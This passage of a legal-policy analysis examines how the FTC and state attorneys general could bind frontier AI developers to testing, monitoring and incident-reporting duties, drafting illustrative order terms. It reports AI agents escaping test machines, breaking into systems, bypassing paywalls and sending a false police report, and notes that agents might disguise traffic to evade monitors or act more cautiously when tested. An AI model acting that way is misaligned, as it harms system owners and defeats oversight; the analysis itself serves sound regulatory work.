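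- State attorneys general have virtually identical powers under their own laws.

The analysis acknowledges that many of the 2023 commitments were vague or concerned future plans, using words such as "developing" and "prioritizing," but it considers others specific enough to enforce at once, such as a promise to test models internally and externally for a list of risks. The same distinction applies to the 2026 accord. A promise to establish standards is hard to break, because the company can always say it is still working on them. But once a company publishes a standard and claims to follow it, the FTC can compare the company's conduct with that standard.

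The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material to consumers. That was easy to show for Eli Lilly's promise to keep its customers' medical information confidential. It is less obvious that someone choosing a chatbot cares how its maker isolates test machines. Business customers who give agents access to their systems might care a great deal, and they may be better witnesses for the FTC.

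If the FTC punishes broken promises, companies may respond by promising less, since publishing a detailed testing policy creates evidence that can be used against them. Some AI policies already use cautious wording, such as the "may" in OpenAI's second policy on outside evaluators, though not necessarily out of fear of the FTC. Companies have the same incentive to disclose less about their failures. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and both companies then received subpoenas.

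Because deception claims may discourage developers from making safety promises, regulators have good reason not to rely on those claims alone. Unfairness claims do not depend on a promise, and laws such as California's S.B. 53 require frontier developers to disclose some information. Customers and investors also ask about safety, so developers that stay silent can lose sales or investment. But these pressures are unlikely to keep developers making the most detailed voluntary promises, which are the most useful to a regulator.

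### The state lawsuits

The states' $17 billion settlement with Meta in August 2026 gave attorneys general a model for cases against AI companies. On the day of the settlement, Colorado attorney general Phil Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state courts. The eight states coordinated their cases and have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

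Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or assisted violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions. They treat several of OpenAI's public commitments as part of a false front:

| What OpenAI told the public | What the states allege |
|---|---|
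| It was a nonprofit | It has largely abandoned that status |
| It would devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research | It did not keep the pledge |
| Its app was suitable for users from age 12 or 13 | It exposes children to serious harm |
| ChatGPT was trustworthy and reliable | It gives dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice |
| It had built in safeguards | Some are easy to get around |

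The pledge about computing power illustrates the White House argument. OpenAI made it voluntarily, and eight states now cite it as evidence of deception. This is also one of the states' more promising allegations, because a court could compare the pledge with OpenAI's records. OpenAI will probably argue that a word like "trustworthy" is too general to be a factual claim, much as TechFreedom argued about promises of accuracy in its comments to the FTC.

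The states also allege that OpenAI designed its models to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would depend on them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Montana bases a claim on its privacy law. These allegations closely follow the ones against Meta, and a settlement would probably resemble Meta's, with age checks and limits for teenagers. It might not address whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

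All eight complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, but only Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count comes closest to an evaluation duty because it concerns the company's conduct before release, not only its advertising. If Iowa wins or settles on that count, a judge could set conditions for future tests, such as checking that the machines are offline.

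Iowa's count and Ferguson's remarks both risk discouraging developers from testing whether a model can hack, which regulators should want them to do. If any test that goes wrong leads to liability, a developer might run fewer tests or easier ones. A rule aimed at careless containment rather than the test itself would avoid most of this risk. It would still make ambitious tests more expensive, which is reasonable when the model may attack someone else's machines.

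Oregon sued OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court on November 17. Attorney General Dan Rayfield accused the company of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety, and put the claim at $2.035 billion (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). California also sued in November and is asking for civil penalties, an injunction and an order to abate a public nuisance. State consumer protection laws generally let a court impose both penalties and injunctions. The injunctions matter more for safety norms, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay a penalty and keep testing its models as before.

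OpenAI has said little in public. In an October statement to Axios about the FTC's subpoenas, its spokesperson said that "safety remains a top priority."

The separate suits also mean that judges in ten or more state courts could give OpenAI different instructions about the same product. The Meta case largely avoided this problem because most states joined in one judgment, with one auditor and one set of terms. The prospect of conflicting orders may push OpenAI toward a single settlement, which would give the states more leverage together than any of them has alone. Private plaintiffs added to the pressure by filing five more suits in the same week as the eight state complaints, including a proposed class action over children's data. But if a private plaintiff settles for money, OpenAI acquires no duties that a regulator could enforce.

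### Character.AI and safeguards a buyer can remove

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. In 2024 a wrongful death suit alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he died by suicide. Several states then investigated the company and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features.

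In October 2026, Character.AI's owner was in bankruptcy and those investigations had not yet produced an order. On October 14, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court, raising concerns that the restrictions were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them. The states had found possible violations, but no one had signed a settlement, so they could only ask the bankruptcy judge to protect users in the sale.

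By late November the coalition had grown to 42 members. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), it objected that the company planned to sell the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, without safeguards for the users. The true number of minors could be higher, since children can give a false age.

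The auction date was December 1. No order required a buyer to keep minors away from the features that Character.AI had restricted. The states had reserved the right to challenge any sale, so they could ask the judge to make that requirement a condition of the sale.

An earlier consent judgment would have put the states in a stronger position, especially if its terms had bound successors, as NHTSA's order for Cruise did. It still might not have been enough, because bankruptcy courts can sell a company's assets free of many claims against the seller, and it was never clear that Rite Aid's testing duties would pass to CVS along with its stores. But the states could at least have shown the court a list of duties the company had already accepted, and the buyer would have had to explain why it should not take them on.

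### Orders that frontier developers have accepted

As of December 5, 2026, no frontier developer appears to have accepted a consent order or consent judgment that requires it to test its AI models for dangerous abilities, monitor them in operation or report harmful failures. Some are bound by orders on other subjects. Meta must follow the FTC's 2020 privacy order and the states' August judgment on teenagers' use of social media. X's order covers the privacy and security of its users' data, not xAI's models.

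OpenAI's memorandum with California comes closest to a binding safety norm, since it preserves a committee's power to halt a release. But it is an agreement, not an order, and it specifies no tests. The White House accord is weaker, because a company that breaks it violates Section 5 of the FTC Act only if the FTC can prove deception or unfairness.

An order could take years. The FTC took about three years to settle with Rite Aid, and the states took almost as long to obtain their judgment against Meta. If the cases against OpenAI proceed at the same pace, the models that attacked Hugging Face will be long out of date by the time a judge signs an order.

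## What an order could require of a frontier AI developer

No frontier developer has yet accepted an order of this kind, so the terms below are for an invented case.

Suppose a developer tests how well its new model can hack by running it as an agent on a machine that should be isolated, but an engineer has left the machine connected to the internet. The agent breaks into the systems of a company that stores files for businesses and the public, and deletes some of the files. The developer finds out nine days later, when the storage company calls. The developer had promised on its website that it tested dangerous abilities only in isolation. The FTC alleges that this promise was deceptive and that the failure to take precautions was unfair, and the developer decides to settle.

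The delay is realistic. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI developers in November, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July attack on Hugging Face until days after it happened.

### Three draft duties

These drafts are illustrations, and no regulator has proposed them.

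> **Illustration of an evaluation duty.** Before a new model first works as an agent, for the developer's staff or for customers, on a machine connected to an outside network, the developer must run every test in Appendix A that checks whether the model leaves an environment it is supposed to stay in. The developer must run those tests, and any test of hacking ability, on machines without such a connection. It must give the independent assessor the full results ten days before the model starts working on a connected machine.

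> **Illustration of a monitoring duty.** The developer must log every command an agent sends during tests or internal work and keep the logs for two years. Its monitoring system must halt the agent within five minutes of any connection to a machine that is not on the approved list for that task. Every six months, the assessor must stage at least 300 forbidden connections without warning, and the system must halt the agent in time in at least 95 percent of cases.

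> **Illustration of an incident duty.** The developer must report to the FTC, and to the owner of the affected system, whenever one of its agents bypasses or tries to bypass a login, access key or payment barrier without the owner's permission, unless a customer told the agent to do so. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning of the event or receiving an allegation of it from anyone. The report must describe everything the developer knows the agent did, and the developer must correct it within 72 hours of learning that it is incomplete.

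### Do the drafts fit the case?

If the FTC won at trial, a court would uphold its order only if the terms were reasonably related to the violation, a test the Supreme Court set in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). A settlement can go further, but under *Local No. 93* (1986), a consent decree must still fall within the general scope of the case. A requirement to keep test machines offline easily meets both standards, because a connected machine caused the harm. The incident duty applies to products as well as tests, a modest extension like the one in Rite Aid's order, which covered more than facial recognition.

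A requirement to test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen would probably fail both standards. The developer could still agree to it in an FTC order, which needs no judge's approval. But a later Commission that wanted to cancel the requirement could point out that it had nothing to do with the complaint.

### Could a judge tell whether the developer broke them?

A duty to use "reasonable containment" would repeat the mistake in LabMD's order. Compliance with the drafts instead depends on facts that testimony or logs can prove: whether the machine had a connection, when the assessor received the results, and how many staged connections the system stopped.

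The appendix listing the tests is a weaker point. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so the parties would want to replace the list without renegotiating the order. But Federal Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to describe the required acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. A list that the assessor could rewrite alone might therefore be unenforceable in a consent judgment. It would be safer to attach the list to the order and keep it in force until the developer and the regulator both sign a revision. The developer could then block a harder test, at least until the regulator persuaded a court or the Commission to impose it.

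The monitoring duty has a different loophole, because the developer writes the list of approved machines. If the developer approved the whole internet for every task, no connection would be forbidden. The order would need to let the assessor reject a list broader than the task required.

### Can anyone measure compliance?

In its data security orders, the FTC faced a trade-off between specific rules, which are easier to enforce, and broad principles, which adapt better. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers the same trade-off for frontier AI. It recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and moving toward rules as regulators gain expertise.

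A consent order cannot follow that advice completely, since a court may refuse to enforce a bare principle. The evaluation draft therefore fixes the procedure (run the tests offline and deliver the results) and leaves the content of the tests open to revision. It sets no pass mark, so the developer could still use a model that escaped in every test, although the assessor and the FTC would know. A pass mark would protect the public better, but setting one would be guesswork until someone had measured what good models do. The parties could agree on one after the first year's results, much as Meta and the government set their targets for housing ads after Meta had built its system.

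The monitoring draft sets a target of 95 percent, but the sample size matters as much as the percentage. Suppose the system halts only 90 percent of forbidden connections. If the assessor staged 20 attempts and required it to halt 19, the system would pass by luck about 39 percent of the time. If the assessor staged 300 and required 285, it would pass less than 1 percent of the time. A system that halts exactly 95 percent would fail the larger test more than 40 percent of the time, so a careful developer would aim higher than the target.

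These figures assume that the staged connections resemble real ones. An agent trying to avoid detection might move more slowly or disguise its traffic, so a system could detect most of the assessor's attempts and still miss the agent's. The assessor would have to keep changing its methods.

Events described in the advocacy groups' complaint provide a rough test of the incident draft. Irreplaceable Education Fund lists AI agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The draft would cover the first three if no customer had asked for them. It would not cover the false police report, because anyone can submit a tip without getting past a barrier. A broader term covering any harmful act would include the false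 report, but the developer would then decide what counted as harmful.

The number of incidents to report could also be a problem. The complaint refers to reports that developers were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. An order could let the developer combine failed attempts in a monthly report, as NHTSA does with minor crashes, and keep the 72-hour deadline for incidents in which an agent got into a system.

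### Internal use

The invented incident happened before release, so an order that applied only to products would not have prevented it. The evaluation draft applies when a model starts connected work for anyone, including the developer's own engineers. The incident draft also covers both internal use and products.

The monitoring draft covers only tests and internal work. Extending it to customers would require the developer to keep two years of records of what each customer's agent did, including private business and personal matters. Approving every website in advance would also be impractical for an agent asked to plan a holiday. A developer could monitor customers' agents in narrower ways, but the FTC has little reason in this case to demand that. Because the draft excludes customers' use, the public would depend on incident reports to learn about failures in products, and a developer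 that monitors poorly will detect fewer incidents to report.

### Is a disaster that has not happened "likely"?

People lost files in the invented case. The hardest legal question is whether the FTC can act when a model has not yet harmed anyone but might one day cause a catastrophe. Section 5(n) covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers." Lawyers disagree about whether a very large harm with a small chance of happening can count as "likely."

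The FTC took the broader view when it ruled against LabMD in 2016, reasoning that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if the probability is low. The commissioners drew on a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver. Very few did, but the burns were severe. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, "a significant risk of concrete harm" also counts as substantial injury. The Third Circuit noted in Wyndham's case that conduct can be unfair under the statute before any injury occurs.

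This reading makes economic sense. Suppose a missing precaution adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $2 million a year. If the precaution costs $200,000, a developer that skips it saves that amount by imposing a much larger expected loss on other people. They cannot reasonably avoid the harm, since most of them have never used the model.

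The argument against counting a small chance of severe harm as "likely" injury rests on the ordinary meaning of the word. A 0.1 percent chance is not likely, however bad the result would be. When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order against LabMD in November 2016, pending the appeal, it said that it did "not read the word 'likely' to include something that has a low likelihood." That ruling was preliminary, and the court based its final decision on the vagueness of the order instead. But the reasoning fits the structure of the statute, in which the size of an injury determines whether it is substantial and its probability determines whether it is likely. If size could make up for probability, the FTC could call almost any powerful technology unfair by imagining a bad enough outcome.

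Evidence would be a problem even under the FTC's reading. The 1980 statement excludes merely speculative harms. In the tractor case, people had already been burned, so the agency could count injuries. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava, which sells phone location data, because the FTC had shown that buyers could use the data to hurt people but not that they were likely to. The FTC added more detail, and in 2024 the judge let the case go ahead.

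An AI executive's general warning about AI does not establish that one company's failure to run a test makes harm probable. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* describes how leaders of AI companies increasingly assert that their technology could threaten humanity, and examines whether anyone can sue before disaster strikes. The lawyers consulted for the article were doubtful.

The narrower reading of "likely" is probably the safer guide to what a court would accept, especially now that judges no longer defer to agencies on unclear statutes. The FTC would do better to base its case on ordinary break-ins. If each hacking test carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the agent escapes, and a developer runs 2,000 independent tests a year, the chance of at least one escape is about 86 percent, which is likely under any reading of the word. The resulting order would require offline machines and working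 alarms, which would also reduce the risk of worse incidents.

New York may have removed the other obstacle to an unfairness case, the need to show injury to consumers when the victim is a company. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), a new state law bans unfair practices in language close to Section 5(n) but does not specify that the injury must be to consumers. It also makes the attorney general responsible for protecting businesses and nonprofits, and only the attorney general can enforce the unfairness provision. The storage company's own losses could support a case under this law, but its definition of unfairness also includes "likely", so the argument over catastrophes would be the same.

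A deception claim based on the developer's promise about isolation would avoid the issue altogether.

### Penalties after *Jarkesy*

An order also needs a penalty that survives a constitutional challenge. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal lawsuits of the kind that courts of law traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing civil penalties for fraud in its own proceedings. The main reason was that civil penalties are meant to punish, which is traditionally a matter for courts of law. Securities fraud was also closely related to the fraud claims those courts had long heard.

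On June 4, 2026, the Court limited the effect of that ruling. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. AT&T argued that it was entitled to a jury. The justices upheld the procedure 8–1 because the agency's order was not binding. A company could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the whole case again to a jury. Until then, no interest accrued, and the agency could not hold the unpaid sum against the company.

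By that reasoning, the penalties for breaking an FTC order look secure, because the government already has to sue for them in federal court. The developer could ask for a jury to decide whether it broke the order, though under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge may set the amount of the penalty. Jurors can more easily decide whether a machine was online than whether a safety program was adequate, which is another reason to write the duties plainly.

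A clause that let the FTC fine the developer directly would be riskier. The Congressional Research Service thinks *AT&T* gives some support to letting companies choose an agency proceeding over a jury trial, and a developer that signed such a clause would arguably have made that choice. But the developer could later dispute its waiver of a jury trial, and the FTC would gain little, since it would still need a court to collect from a company that refused to pay.

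Relying on the courts also gives the Justice Department some control over enforcement. The Congressional Research Service warns that the department may decline a case because of its budget or priorities. Section 16 of the FTC Act provides a partial remedy: the FTC can notify the attorney general of a penalty case and sue for itself if the department does not act within 45 days. State attorneys general sue in state courts, where the Seventh Amendment does not apply.

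### What the new statutes already require

Some frontier developers already have many of these duties by law, so an order imposing those duties on them would be redundant. California's S.B. 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York finished amending its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply.

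| | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| Developers with extra duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | No revenue threshold |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened; the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
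| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 under the Act as adopted |

Both state laws make a developer's own safety policy binding. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it measures dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of internal use. If the developer does not follow the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the public was deceived or injured. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons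 within 30 days.

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's *S. 8828* imposes nearly the same duty, but developers need the new state office's agreement to use a different schedule. Neither statute requires particular tests.

### Why the invented incident might go unreported

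California defines four kinds of "critical safety incident," and the invented break-in fits none of them comfortably:

- Someone gains access to the model's internal values, or steals or changes them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
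- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The agent in the example destroyed files but injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category might apply if the agent had hidden what it was doing, but an agent that only used an open internet connection deceived no one. Even with deception, the developer could dispute whether the event increased the risk of catastrophe. New York uses the same four categories, so its much shorter deadline would not matter for an incident outside them.

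California legislators limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, according to a California Assembly summary of the amendments. This spares the state many minor reports but excludes near misses. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

The EU code comes closer, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. But the AI Act mainly applies to models on the European market, and the agent in the example was still in testing.

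An order would add most to California and New York law through its duty to report incidents. That duty would cover break-ins that hurt no one and require the developer to report to the company whose systems its agent entered. The developer would also have to correct its reports, whereas the state laws provide only that it "may" amend them. In addition, the order would require outside verification. Both state laws require a developer to describe its approach to outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a model, but it could apparently comply by disclosing that they were not involved at all.

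How the penalties compare is less predictable. If a developer sent a report 30 days late, the FTC could seek up to about $1.6 million at its current daily maximum. California's limit is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer becomes "large" and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. The state penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report incidents. The EU's maximum rises with revenue and could reach $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

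### The federal effort to displace state laws

Congress may replace the state statutes before they have much effect. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had just passed a frontier safety bill.

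Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The sponsors' announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, describes independent audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard meant to prevent differing state rules. The penalties would be much higher than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the Act, and the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk. The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

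Other proposals go further. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 5, 2026.

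A federal statute preempting state law would not cancel an FTC order, which is already federal. Its effect on state settlements would depend on its wording. If Congress displaced laws written specifically for AI but spared general consumer protection statutes, a state judgment over a broken promise would probably survive. If Congress displaced any state requirement about catastrophic risk, a developer could ask a court to release it from duties it had accepted under state law. An attorney general who wanted lasting terms would therefore have good reason to tie them closely to deception and ordinary harm.

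### Who could be the assessor

The drafts depend on an assessor who can see unreleased models and internal records. Until recently, no outsider had that kind of access for long. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

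OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study how they work. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements are good evidence that detailed outside assessment is practical, since both companies let evaluators in while still developing new models. They would need several changes to serve as supervision under an order. The developer decided whom to admit and what to show them, and nothing public suggests that it was barred from ending the arrangement. An order could forbid the developer to dismiss an assessor without the regulator's consent. The FTC should receive a copy without the redactions that protect secrets from the public. The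 assessor would also have to report to the FTC directly and on a schedule, not only when it had something to publish.

If METR were chosen for the job, it might have to judge controls that it had helped to improve or had failed to question, because it already works inside both companies. It could recover some independence by giving up its voluntary work for any developer it assessed under an order. But if each of the few organizations able to do this work had to choose between the two roles, developers might lose their best voluntary critics. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently also worry about independence, since their bill would require a yearly federal report on whether outside verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

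A security firm with no AI specialists can do much of the work in the drafts, such as checking whether a test machine is offline, staging forbidden connections and comparing logs with incident reports. Regulators already order this kind of review in small cases. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) describes a $515,000 Massachusetts settlement that requires a medical billing company to undergo continuing independent security assessments. Only the tests in Appendix A need someone who understands how models behave and can tell when a model has recognized a test and is acting more cautiously than usual. An order could split the work between two firms, which would widen the choice of assessors and make each firm less dependent on the developer.

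### Bargaining without the people affected

Suppose the FTC and the developer sign all three drafts. Neither the storage company nor the people whose files the agent deleted took part in the negotiations. Competitors' lawyers may treat the 72-hour deadline as a standard, although nobody asked the competitors whether it was workable. A legislature would have held hearings and voted in public, whereas the FTC would take comments for 30 days, after the two sides had agreed.

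An order can draw on a failure that legislators did not foresee. California enacted its definition of a critical safety incident in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the definition fits that kind of event badly. FTC investigators who had read the logs and questioned the engineers would know how an agent got out and which alarm had failed, and could write a duty that addressed both. Troutman's report makes a related point about state settlements in general, describing the ordinary ones as "where the practical boundaries of the law are set."

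But regulators can learn only from the failures they hear about. Troutman counted 307 state actions and announcements on privacy, security and AI from 2020 to April 2026. Of the 36 on AI, it classified three as concerning the safety of AI models. With so few cases, regulators may fit an order too closely to the latest accident, and the next agent may cause harm without leaving its test environment.

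In their November lawsuit, the advocacy groups are asking one court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in an attempt to avoid both private bargaining and orders that bind one company at a time. But private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, which the state's attorney general does not have to do, and a judge may be reluctant to write safety rules for most of an industry.

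The objection is more serious for some terms than for others. Requiring a developer to keep hacking tests offline harms hardly anyone outside the company, so the absence of other parties matters little. It matters much more if an order makes a developer record what its customers do, or delays a product that hospitals are waiting for. Those terms call for a public process before they spread. New York has created such a process, which could also consider the less controversial terms. The RAISE Act's new office can write regulations that add reporting requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could therefore propose a broader duty to report break-ins, hear from the companies and the public, and then apply the duty to every frontier developer operating in the state.
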